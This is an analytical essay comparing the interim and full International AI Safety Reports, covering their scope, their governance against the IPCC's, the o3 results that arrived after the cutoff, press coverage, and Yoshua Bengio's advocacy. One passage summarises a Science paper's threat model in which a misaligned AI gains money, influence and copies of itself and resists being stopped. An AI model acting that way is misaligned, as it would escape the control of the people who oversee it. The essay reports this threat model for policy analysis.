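| Define more closely which AI is in scope | A fuller definition with much the same boundary | In part |
| Give more nuanced and concise assessments | Better on details, unchanged on the largest questions | Hardly |

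### The promises of May 2024

The environment section improved most. The full report separates the energy used to train models from the energy used to run them, and finds that running them takes more, accounting for 60 to 70% of the energy Google and Meta used for AI in 2022. It also estimates that AI causes 0.1 to 0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, based on data centres and data networks causing about 1% and AI using 10 to 28% of the energy in data centres. The estimate is a little loose because the 1% includes networks and the AI share does not. The section also covers water, chip factories and the nuclear power deals that technology companies signed in 2024.

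The International AI Safety Report also addresses a gap in the interim report, which gave no estimate of how likely its electricity projection was. The full report projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 1 to 5 gigawatts, and concludes that energy supply will probably not stop growth before then. Running at five gigawatts all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, half the interim figure.

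The section may have improved because of the extra time, or because the thirteen new writers included Emma Strubell, who is known for research on the energy use of language models.

The section on the AI divide doubled in length but moved away from the promised coverage of unequal access to AI's benefits, which Bengio had wanted expanded. The new section, titled "Global AI R&D divide", is about who can build the technology. It is better informed on that subject than the interim report was. American developers produced 56% of notable models in 2023, the cost of training a leading model was growing two- to threefold a year, and a top AI chip that the interim report had priced at $15,000 now cost $20,000 to $30,000. The full report acknowledges that it has no evidence that training programmes in poorer countries lead to significant AI models there.

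But poor electricity and internet networks now appear mainly as obstacles to developing AI, rather than to using it. Some of the missing material is in the section on jobs, including a warning that companies in rich countries may automate work they used to send abroad. The full report also cites an analysis of ten studies in which women were about 25% less likely than men to use generative AI.

Bengio sought outside input roughly as he had said he would. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. OpenAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, although OpenAI's o1 model is the report's main example of recent progress. The four British organisations outside government that had helped with the interim report all returned, but this time groups from Australia, Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye joined them. The UK government maintains that industry had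 no influence over the content, while Bengio thanks the reviewers for making the report more comprehensive. Both can be true if the writers decided which comments to accept. The report lists the reviewers but not their comments, so outsiders cannot tell which passages changed as a result.

The full report assesses individual studies better than the interim report did, but inconsistently. It cites a survey of 1,403 British adults on the fear of deepfakes and adds that the sample was limited and not representative of the world. It also cautions that tests of AI often give different results when repeated on new data. But it reports that India's concentration of AI talent has grown by 263% since 2016 without giving a starting level or explaining the measure. It also removes the interim report's second-hand figure for OpenAI's daily running costs from the section on the divide but keeps it in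 the chapter on computing power, although the figure was by then nearly two years out of date.

Bengio's hope for more concise assessments was the least fulfilled. The full report's executive summary repeats the interim report's sentence on the pace of progress, and its passage on loss of control describes the same three camps of experts.

The International AI Safety Report does better on narrower questions, where it gives officials a list they could act on. It names tasks that most experts agree AI can perform, such as small and medium-sized programming jobs. It also names tasks that most agree AI cannot perform, including household work by robots, consistently avoiding false statements, and carrying out a programming or research project over several days without help.

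### Additions nobody had promised

Bengio did not list open models among the improvements, but the full report has eight pages on them. The section calls them "open-weight" models because anyone can download their weights, or parameters. It organises the evidence around "marginal risk", the danger that an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or other tools.

Judged this way, open release looks harmless in one case and damaging in another. In early studies, people using 2023 chatbots obtained information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. But several studies found that the open release of image generators led to many more sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The International AI Safety Report also identifies a weakness in the method. If each new model adds only slightly to the risk of the last,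 a regulator could approve every one and still end up with an unacceptable total risk, so someone has to set an overall limit first. The interim report's paragraph on open models had no conclusion. The full report's section reaches one about how to judge a release but leaves the decision to governments.

The full International AI Safety Report also added a standard ending to its sections on risk, which sets out the missing evidence and the difficulties for policymakers. According to the section on jobs, for example, there is little evidence about which measures, including retraining, protect workers. According to the section on market concentration, there is no established way to model how a fault in one widely used AI system would spread. A government could commission research on either point, so these passages are more useful than a general statement that experts are uncertain.

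Two findings on security had also changed since May. The interim report said there was no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By December, researchers had built systems that found and exploited some weaknesses on their own and, with human help, discovered a previously unknown one in widely used software. On biological weapons, the interim report found no clear evidence that AI helped more than the internet. The full report describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access. One company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. Officials still relying on the interim report at the end of 2024 would have had outdated information about both risks.

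### Fifteen days after the cut-off

The International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. This is a form of "inference scaling", which means using more computation on each problem instead of on training. The report already covered inference scaling at length because OpenAI had introduced o1, an earlier reasoning model, in September 2024.

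In a two-page note at the front of the full report, Bengio described o3's results as significantly stronger than those of any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. His chart plots four of them:

- FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics
- AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for elite students
- SWE-bench, which uses real software engineering problems
- ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy and AI had found very hard

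The note gives the scores only in a chart. Bengio singled out the ARC-AGI result as a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The result is well documented because the organisation behind the test ran it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles in a set kept mostly secret, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

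The comparison with GPT-4o makes the jump look larger than it was. Kowatek's blog post *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives 32% for o1 and 53% for the best earlier system, which combined a language model with a search program. The chapters of the full report give results from before o3 for the other tests. o1 had scored 83% on qualifying exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best system on a selected part of SWE-bench had reached 45% by August 2024.

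All these scores are now out of date. In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad questions and outperformed PhD-level experts on science tests, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and AI has advanced further since.

The note also leaves out the conditions behind the ARC-AGI result. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the test's public practice puzzles. Each puzzle cost about $26 at the lower setting and about $4,560 at the higher one, whereas a person would do it for about $5. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this version differed from the one ARC Prize had tested, so the delegates in Paris were reading about a model that the public never got to use. Bengio did warn that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world.

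### What had aged by launch day

Some parts of the report were outdated only in their figures or dates. The chapters present o1's results as the best available, but they no longer were by 29 January. The environment section describes a US Department of Energy study of data centres as due for publication by the end of 2024, a date that had passed four weeks earlier.

The discussion of abstract reasoning was out of date in a more important way. The International AI Safety Report cites some scientists who argue that AI lacks the human capacity for it, and others who claim that current systems cannot reason logically at all. It also presents contrary evidence and mentions ARC-AGI as a test on which AI had started to do well. Even so, a reader who saw only the chapter would have thought the sceptics' case was stronger in January than it was.

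The same is true of the outlook for progress. According to the chapter on future capabilities, expert opinion and the available evidence support the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances. Bengio's note treats the o3 results as evidence that the pace may stay high or accelerate. These statements are compatible, but they would give a minister different expectations. Later events fit the note better. By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, thought continued improvement more likely than a plateau.

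The cost of reasoning models had also begun to change. The chapters warn that these models need much more computation every time someone uses them, and Bengio cited R1 as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. His one sentence on R1 did not mention that DeepSeek had released the model's weights publicly, which was directly relevant to the report's new section on open-weight models. That section still used Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example of the state of the art.

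Other passages held up well, above all the one on inference scaling. The International AI Safety Report had described performance as rising roughly with the logarithm of the computation spent on a problem, so that each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. On ARC-AGI, using 172 times as much computation raised o3's score by about 12 percentage points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. These two measurements are consistent with the report's description but too few to confirm it.

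The report's account of AI's uneven abilities also proved accurate. Even with the larger amount of computation, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy. The judgement that AI could not manage projects lasting several days remained correct through most of the following year. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that measured the longest software tasks the best systems could complete half the time. In January 2025 these were tasks that took people about 40 minutes, and by August they were tasks that took just over two hours.

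The International AI Safety Report attributed recent gains mainly to training with more computing power and data. That was accurate for the years it covered but a poor guide to 2025, when gains came largely without bigger training runs, as Bengio and colleagues wrote when they introduced the first Key Update. The report had, however, identified inference scaling as a possible alternative.

None of the main findings was false on the day of publication, partly because some of them ruled out so little. A forecast that allows for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress is hard to contradict. The chapters did not cover how the odds of these outcomes had shifted, so readers needed Bengio's note for that.

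### Why the chair could add January's news

Dozens of people wrote and reviewed the chapters. A new result on reasoning would have affected those on capabilities, cyberattacks, jobs and energy, among others. To include it properly, the writers would have had to revise each of those chapters, then either show the changes to people who had already approved an earlier version or publish conclusions those people had not seen.

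A signed note avoided this. Bengio had the final say on content, so he could add a note on his own authority, and he wrote it in the first person. According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the chair or any other individual. But the note plainly gives the chair's view, so he could call o3 a breakthrough without anyone else having to agree.

It is not known whether the panel saw the note before publication. The rules entitled its members to a near-final version of the report, but that version could have gone out before o3 existed. Bengio mentions R1, so he was still working on the note in January, which probably left too little time for a full round of comments from the 33 nominees. He may have sent it to them for information. Knott, a university lecturer, calls it a "last minute" addition in the slides *2025 AI Safety Report*. That fits the dates, but Knott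 did not contribute to the report and may have inferred it.

Footnotes in the key findings, the executive summary and the two sections on current and future capabilities also direct readers to the note. The sections on the research divide, the environment and open-weight models do not begin with one, although Bengio names energy use among the subjects that o3 affects. An official who went straight to the environment section would have seen no sign there of developments since early December.

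Readers did not always notice when a view was the chair's alone. *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (Jackson, 2025), published three days before the Paris summit, opened with the o3 breakthrough and attributed the account of it to the report as a whole. This presented Bengio's reading of a company announcement as the view of 96 experts. Bengio's care about what o3 did not show limited the harm, but the arrangement depends heavily on the chair's judgement.

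### How much of the gap was avoidable

Any report on a fast-moving field has to stop somewhere. A cutoff of 21 December would have let the full report include o3 but not R1, and a later cutoff would have missed something else. Shortening the gap between writing and publication helps little. The interim report was still being edited in the last nine days before publication, but it was out of date within four months, as the best score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from 49% in May 2024 to 70% in September.

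The arithmetic also supports the objection. The full report was the latest edition for 370 days, until the second report replaced it in February 2026. Its text was 55 days old when it was published and 425 days old when it was replaced, an average of 240. Publishing on the cut-off date itself, which no one could have done, would have reduced the average only to 185, because most of the ageing came from the year between editions. For governments preparing for Paris, though, the text's age when they met matters more than the average. It was 67 days old by then, and 55 of those days had passed before publication.

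Checking and laying out a text of more than 200 pages necessarily took some of those 55 days, and Christmas fell in the middle. The note mentions R1, so the document was still open to changes in January. Final production was therefore fairly quick, taking no more than 28 days. Translation did not delay the report, since the UK government added the summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish on 18 February, after the summit.

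That leaves at least 27 days in December. The panel may have been reading the near-final text, the writers may have been answering its comments, or the report may have been finished and held for a date closer to the summit. The published dates don't show which of these happened, but a log of drafts and comments or a record of when the secretariat set the launch date could. The case for a deliberate wait still rests on the government's earlier promise to publish to coincide with the summit, and it is not known how many of the 55 days such a wait would explain.

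If the report was delayed, the delay gave it time to mention o3 and R1. The original timetable allowed publication in the week before Christmas, which could have been just before OpenAI announced o3. A report published before that announcement would have reached the Paris summit with the same chapters but no mention of either model.

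## Which limits came from the mandate and not from the deadline

Before the writing began, the British government ruled out some of the material that readers later found missing from the report, so a different deadline would not have added it. The government set these limits in two short documents, the commission of November 2023 and the principles and procedures of February 2024.

### What the rules excluded

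The UK government commissioned the writers to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further study, but not to produce new research. They could not test a model themselves, or run their own poll of experts on the likelihood of losing control of AI if nobody had published a good one. They also had no access to research that governments keep secret, and a few more months would not have changed that. Bengio and his team noted in the full report that much of the work on biological and chemical risk is classified, which makes a thorough assessment difficult.

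The rules let the writers cite high-quality work that hadn't been peer reviewed. The team listed six signs of quality, including a clear account of the methods, a fair discussion of objections, and influence in the scientific community. A paper published the month before could hardly have had such influence. The team called these signs "criteria" in the interim report and "indicators" in the full report, so it probably applied them with some discretion. Strict use of them would have kept the newest results out of any edition, no matter how late the writers stopped.

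By 2026 the team had found a way to include new research without doing all of it themselves. In the second report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These were more specific than the earlier statement to policymakers that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The synthesis-only rule therefore limited the report less than it seemed to, provided that someone else could do the research in time.

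The UK government required the report to make no policy recommendations and to stay neutral on policy issues. The interim team went further and left out policy interventions altogether. In both the interim and the full report, the team also declined to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. The rules did not require these omissions. Whether a law reduced some harm or slowed a company down is a question of fact, and a review can summarise the research on it without recommending policy. The second report comes closer to this by describing how a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements.

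The ban did not keep out every call to action. In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio and his team wrote that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. That principle, which holds that governments should not wait for certainty before guarding against serious harm, is a position in policy debates. In the full report, they kept the urgent need, replaced consensus with international agreement, and dropped the principle. The result is still advice, though it is so general that few governments would object to it.

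The mandate required the report to present agreement and disagreement objectively, so any edition would have set rival views side by side, whatever its deadline. But this requirement did not excuse the interim report's failure to weigh some of those views.

### Who decides when the panel disagrees

After the panel comments on a draft, the chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still object after seeing the near-final version may have their objections printed.

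Only panel members have this right. The rules give no similar right to a writer or senior adviser who disagrees with the chair, and they do not require the chair to answer an objection or explain a decision.

Bengio has named the IPCC as an inspiration for the report, but the IPCC approves its summaries very differently. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2018), experts review a first draft for at least six weeks, and then governments and experts review a second for at least eight. Governments then submit another round of written comments on the summary for policymakers. Finally, their delegates meet to agree on the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. The synthesis report that closes each cycle has a summary of five to ten pages, and the session that approves the summary and the longer text takes five to seven working days.

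Governments agree every sentence of an IPCC summary but do not negotiate the wording of the full report's chapters. In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) calls the first process "approval" and the second "acceptance", by which governments endorse the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced. Bengio's executive summary needs no government's consent, so the AI report differs most from an IPCC report in the part that ministers are most likely to read.

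The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC both allow for dissent. If the IPCC cannot reach consensus on a report, its principles require it to explain the differing views and to record them on request. But its members must first make every effort to agree, and none of them has the power to settle a disagreement, as Bengio does for the AI report.

De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that this procedure gives governments a sense of owning the result. It also gives them a chance to dilute it. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, during which the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and others weakened its message.

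Outsiders know about that bargaining because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a specialist news service, attended it. The IPCC also publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. The British rules called for an open process but did not require the AI team to publish any of these. Any influence governments have on the AI report is therefore harder to trace, though they have less power over it than over an IPCC summary.

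The IPCC's procedure would also have been too slow for the Seoul summit. Its two main reviews take at least fourteen weeks, or 98 days, unless the member governments decide otherwise. Bengio's team had 106 days from the naming of the panel to the interim report, which would have left eight days for everything else. Publishing before the summit required a light procedure, whatever other reasons the British government had for choosing one, and to that extent the deadline helped shape the mandate.

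### Ireland's two objections

The interim report has a one-page appendix headed "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked at Science Foundation Ireland, the state research funder.

Seoighe's first objection was that the general tone was excessively negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he thought the language could make readers think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

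In the other entry, Seoighe made two requests for future editions. He wanted an assessment of how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, including the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the harm. He also wanted the report to cover human rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it. He called their absence a significant omission.

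The complaint about tone is partly about the commission. The British government had asked for a report on capabilities and risks, and the writers left a full assessment of benefits out of scope. A report with that scope will sound gloomier than its writers may be. They could still choose their words, though, and the full report seems to respond to Seoighe's point. It opens by saying that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. In one of its key findings, it also warns that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and stresses that people's choices will determine the outcome. Neither passage is in the interim report, though no document links them to Seoighe.

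Seoighe had less success with human rights. The full report has no section on human rights assessments or education, although it does cover the manipulation of public opinion. The second report narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments, including the one by the UN's scientific panel. After two more editions, the report was therefore further from what he had asked for.

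Neither the full report nor the second report has a "Differing views" appendix, and the footnotes in the full report's key findings and executive summary point only to the chair's note on o3. But the contributors to the full report wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Seoighe was still on the panel and may have been satisfied, or may have seen no use in objecting again.

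### Which limits survived the extra time

Comparing editions is one way to tell which limits came from the mandate and which from the deadline. A limit that disappeared once the writers had more time plausibly came from the deadline, while one that persisted more likely came from the mandate.

| Limit in the interim report | Full report | Second report | Written rule behind it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
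| No full discussion of open-weight models | Gone | Gone | None | Deadline |
| No policy recommendations | Still there | Still there | Commission and procedures | Mandate |
| No coverage of autonomous weapons and other military uses | Still there | No section on them | None | Choice of scope |
| General-purpose AI only | Still there | Still there, with fewer risks covered | Commission, which specified frontier AI | Mandate, which the chair kept to |

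The mandate explicitly banned recommendations, so that limit would have applied regardless of the deadline. The gap on open-weight models is the limit most likely to have come from the deadline, because the rules allowed the topic and the full report gave it its own section.

The interim and full reports both exclude military uses of AI, though neither the commission nor the procedures mention the subject. Both reports raise it while discussing narrow AI, give autonomous weapons as an example, and leave such topics to other forums in almost the same words. The chair had the final say on scope, so the exclusion was formally Bengio's decision. Governments may have preferred it, but there is no record that they asked for it.

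The full report repeats the interim report's explanation for covering only general-purpose AI but omits the mention of limited time, so the restriction evidently did not depend on the deadline. It did not depend entirely on the mandate either, because the procedures let the chair set the scope, and the team wrote in January 2025 that the scope of future reports was undecided. The team could have widened the subject for 2026, but after consultation it chose to narrow the range of risks.

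More time does not always produce broader coverage. The second report came a year after the full report, yet it has no sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, even though the full report had greatly expanded the environment section.

The test's main weakness is that other things besides the time available changed between May 2024 and January 2025. Bengio and his team wrote in the full report that extensive feedback from scientists, companies, civil society and policymakers had "strongly informed" the text. Thirteen writers also joined. Two of them, Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor, had already led published studies of open models, so the new section may owe as much to them as to the longer schedule. Recruiting people and collecting feedback also take time, so their absence in May 2024 could reasonably be attributed to the deadline too, but "the deadline" would then cover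 everything the team had not yet managed to do by that date.

The test also cannot distinguish a rule from a preference, because both persist. It is more reliable for ruling out the deadline as the cause of a limit than for showing that the mandate caused it.

### Whether government sponsorship softened the wording

The British government commissioned the report, owns it and supplied most of the secretariat. The secretariat had to coordinate the edits and advise the chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Several panel members were serving officials, including nominees from the US Department of Commerce and the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates. Officials could therefore ask for gentler language, and writers who wanted to keep thirty governments involved had a reason to use it without being asked.

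There were safeguards against this. The chair chose the writers and made the final decision on every sentence. In his forewords to both reports, Bengio wrote that the UK government's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him. The executive summary of the interim report and the opening of the full report state that the experts who wrote the reports had full collective discretion over the content. A disclaimer in each adds that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a government can back the report without accepting its findings, and the writers can publish findings that a government dislikes.

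These statements come from the people whose independence is in question, so the text is better evidence. One of Seoighe's two recorded objections was that the interim report was too negative, and Bengio published the report with that objection attached. If governments had controlled the wording, Seoighe would have had less to object to. The full report still lists large-scale unemployment, terrorism using AI and loss of control among the worst outcomes, and its findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons are more worrying than the interim report's.

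The report added reassurance about everyday uses of AI and dropped the precautionary principle. Either change could be a concession to governments, but the reassurance is accurate, and removing a contested policy principle brought the text closer to the neutrality that the rules required.

There is no public evidence that any government had a finding removed or weakened. Without the drafts and the panel's comments, though, outsiders would probably not know if this had happened.

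Governments have since distanced themselves further from the report's text. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues say that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. They name China and the United Kingdom among the countries that nominated panel members. They do not name the United States, which had a nominee on the panel for both earlier reports, or explain its absence.

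## How the two launches were presented to the public

Governments could not veto the report's text, but they wrote the press releases and forewords that went out with it. Journalists on a deadline often read little else, so whatever ministers chose to stress had a good chance of reaching the public.

### May 2024: disagreement and Bletchley

In its release of 17 May 2024, the UK government stressed that the experts disagreed about what AI could already do, how quickly it would improve, and how likely it was to cause mass unemployment, terrorism or a loss of control. This was a fair account of the interim report's executive summary, except that it left out the experts' broad agreement that the AI of the time lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require.

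The government was less careful in the opening sentence, where it promised "new research" on the impact AI could have if governments and society failed to deepen their collaboration on safety. The writers had done no new research and had not studied what more or less collaboration would change. Bengio also oversold the report by repeating the claim about collaboration almost word for word in his blog post.

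Much of the release was about Britain. The government named Bletchley four times, called the country a "trailblazer in AI safety" and mentioned the initial £100 million behind its AI Safety Institute. It also printed endorsements from thirteen experts, all of whom had worked on the report as writers, advisers or panel members. Nuria Oliver, the Spanish panel member, called the report the most comprehensive and balanced view of the risks to date.

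The forewords to the interim report have a similar tone. Michelle Donelan credited the "Bletchley Effect", meaning the power of bringing brilliant people together, and described the report as a study of opportunities as well as risks. However, Bengio and his team say two pages later that they did not try to assess AI's benefits comprehensively. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for ways of reducing risk that would suit both developed and developing countries. The heading of Lee's foreword includes "a Call to Action", although Bengio's team declined to comment on which policies would be appropriate.

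### January 2025: a handbook, agents and opportunity

By the second launch, a Labour government had replaced Sunak's Conservatives and France was about to host the summit. The UK government's release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, does not mention Bletchley. It made the new claim that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety".

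In their joint foreword to the full report, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, the French and British ministers for AI and technology, used the phrase "global reference point". This fits the contents better than "handbook", because a handbook gives instructions, and Bengio and his team recommended no policies. They called the report a snapshot of research that in many cases was not yet settled, and they considered methods of managing the risks to be at an early stage.

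The release also credited the report to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries", the UN, the EU and the OECD. There were 96 experts, and these countries and organisations had nominated only the 33 panel members. Mila, Bengio's institute, gave the correct total in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) but made the same mistake about nominations. The rounding is harmless, but the mistake about nominations makes the report look like the work of government appointees.

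The government also gave AI agents more prominence and more ability than the writers had. According to the release, AI systems were "increasingly capable of acting as AI agents" that plan and carry out complex tasks. In the key findings, the writers said that many companies were investing in agents as a possible direction for progress, and that sophisticated agents *would* be able to complete longer projects. The government's claim was exaggerated but had some basis, since the writers did report modest advances in some of the relevant skills, such as using a computer without help. Mila used the government's phrase the same day, and *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (Lowey, 2025), a story published two weeks later in a Canadian research-policy newsletter, opens with it.

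Kyle's statement was mostly about the economy. He tied the report to the government's growth plan, said it would help decision-makers "seize the opportunities of AI", and promised more jobs and more money in people's pockets. The International AI Safety Report had found that many people could lose their current jobs and that new jobs might make up for some or all of the loss. Chappaz presented safety as the basis for trust and therefore for adoption, which was close to France's theme for the summit.

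The ministers' emphasis changed much more between the two launches than the report's did. Donelan called AI "the defining technology challenge of our time" in the May release, while Chappaz and Kyle called it "the defining opportunity of our generation" in the January foreword.

### What Bengio said as chair and in his own name

In his forewords, Bengio was more modest than the ministers. He described the interim report as only the beginning of a journey and said he expected it had missed some evidence and perspectives. In January he listed what had improved and said he hoped the report would help people benefit from AI safely.

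Bengio kept to this role in an interview with the Associated Press (AP) on the day of the second launch. Many outlets carried the interview, including the website of the American television station WSLS, in *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025). He told AP that the experts disagreed about when AI would surpass people and what would happen then, and that nobody had a crystal ball. He said the aim was not to propose a particular way of evaluating AI systems.

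Bengio's blog post on the interim report went a little further. He pointed out that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested". But the last of his "main takeaways" was that society should use its power to shape AI as soon as possible, because nobody knew how long it would take to reach human-level AI. The executive summary says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's future. Bengio added the link between urgency and human-level AI without marking it as his own view.

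Bengio spoke much more freely in the week before the Paris summit. On 5 February 2025, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) introduced him as the report's author and quoted his warning that companies and countries were putting their effort into winning a race rather than into safety. The next day he presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris, where he called for heavier international regulation and said his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years (*International report warns against loss of control over AI*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

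The full report does not support a date like that. It calls loss of control hypothetical and notes that some experts think the gravest risks are decades away. Bengio was entitled to his own view, but he expressed it in Paris while presenting a report whose writers did not agree on one.

### The Science paper

The best-known case of his two roles came at the first launch. On 20 May 2024, three days after the interim report and one day before the Seoul summit, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), which had circulated as a preprint the previous autumn. Bengio is the first of its 25 authors. Five others had worked on the interim report: Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, and the senior advisers Andrew Yao, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell. None of the sixteen people who drafted the report was an author of the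 paper.

The argument of the Science paper is roughly this:

1. Companies are racing to build AI that can pursue goals on its own. Systems that outperform people in many critical fields may arrive this decade or next.
2. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, because training captures those goals only imperfectly.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals could gain money, influence and copies of itself, and people might be unable to stop it. Competition could also push companies and armies to hand over control voluntarily.
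4. Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early, so governments should act before the evidence is complete.

The authors then demanded that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy and halt work on them if worrying abilities appear. They also said developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and should be legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Major companies and public funders, they said, should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The authors wanted rules that tighten automatically when AI gains certain abilities and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about the pace of AI could still support the same law.

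The interim report and the *Science* paper both say that developers understand little about how their models work and that tests can miss dangerous abilities. The interim team wrote that policymakers must judge how much caution to show when a risk is still ambiguous, while Bengio and his co-authors in *Science* told policymakers how much caution to show.

The word "consensus" adds to the confusion. The interim report is largely about how much experts disagree. The Science paper acknowledged that there was no consensus about how extreme risks arise or how to manage them, yet it called itself a "consensus paper", which can only mean that its 25 authors agreed with each other. Both documents had Bengio's name at the top, and anyone following the news that week could have heard from them both that experts were divided and that they had reached a consensus.

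The chair's advocacy arguably helped the report, because it can bring the report into news stories that would otherwise leave it out. Journalists have little to write about in a literature review without recommendations. They are more likely to cover a group of Turing Award winners and Nobel laureates telling governments to be ready to halt AI development, and that story needs background, which the report can supply.

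At least one news story covered the interim report alongside the Science paper. *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk*, a news-agency story that the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran on the summit's first day, is mainly about the Science paper. In it, Russell complains that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies. Later in the story, four paragraphs discuss the interim report. Without the Science paper, the agency might not have returned to the report four days after its launch.

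Bengio's advocacy may have hurt the report. He has the final say over its content, so a reader who sees him campaigning for licences can reasonably wonder whether the report favours them too. His campaigning also gives a government that opposes regulation an excuse to dismiss the evidence along with his demands, and the press may attribute those demands to the report.

Free Malaysia Today's photo caption is evidence for the last of these. It says that the report itself "pushed for tighter regulations", although the calls were Bengio's own. No government is known to have cited his advocacy as a reason to ignore the report. Bengio also probably did not use his final say to promote his own opinion, because the sections on loss of control give a lot of room to people who find it implausible.

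In May 2024 neither effect can have been large, because much of the publicity for the Science paper left Bengio out. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) names Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman but not Bengio. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), a release about the Toronto research institute's own five co-authors, also omits him, as does the story in The Star. The culture magazine Dazed did name him. Most readers of the other coverage could not have known from it that the same person had led both projects. The paper itself lists Bengio's university posts and several co-authors' company positions but not his role as chair of the report.

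Timing the paper for the summit made a clash between Bengio's roles as report chair and advocate more likely, but the British government had known his views. The preprint came out around the time of the Bletchley summit, so his views were public when he took the job or very soon afterwards. They also gave him a practical reason to keep the two roles separate, since people were going to look for signs of bias. He did this least well in his February 2025 talk, where he presented the evidence and made his demands on the same stage.

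Bengio has since separated his own views from the report more clearly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper from the month of the Paris summit, he and his co-authors refer readers to the full report for a survey of the risks, then make their own case that a loss of control could end in human extinction. When the second report came out, Transformer's interview with him, *Yoshua Bengio*, marked which answers he gave as a researcher and not as chair, including his hope for an international agreement. A label like that is easy to add and would have prevented the mistake in the caption.

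### What the headlines took from the reports

On the day of the first launch, the British press followed the government's account. *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says* (Landi, 2024) described the lack of agreement in nearly the same words as the press release, as did a story in The Star four days later. Landi also thought that governments had nominated all the experts. In Canada, Hemmadi had evidently read more than the press release. His article, *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* (2024), called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review", noted that it made no explicit recommendations and described its concerns as well-worn.

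AP's story dominated coverage of the second launch. Newspapers and broadcasters reprinted it under their own headlines, such as the Idaho Business Review's *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*. AP began with job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok". Euronews' *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* (2025) replaced "running amok" with society losing control over the technology, which is closer to the report. Neither version mentions that the experts broadly agreed current systems could not cause such a loss of control.

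The trade press had more space to cover the report. Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* covered inequality, the environment and the poorly paid "ghost work" behind AI models before weapons and cyberattacks, and made clear that the report drew few firm conclusions.

The Science paper had its own headlines. For example, the Irish Examiner ran a version of the story in The Star under the headline *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI*, and the Ghana News Agency ran one under *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI, experts warn at summit*.

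| Outlet or writer | Subject of the story | What the headline was about | Summit in the headline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landi | Interim report | Experts' uncertainty | No |
| Hemmadi | Interim report | Pace of progress and risks | No |
| The Star | Science paper | Call for leaders to "get serious" | Yes |
| Irish Examiner | Science paper | Call for leaders to "get serious" | No |
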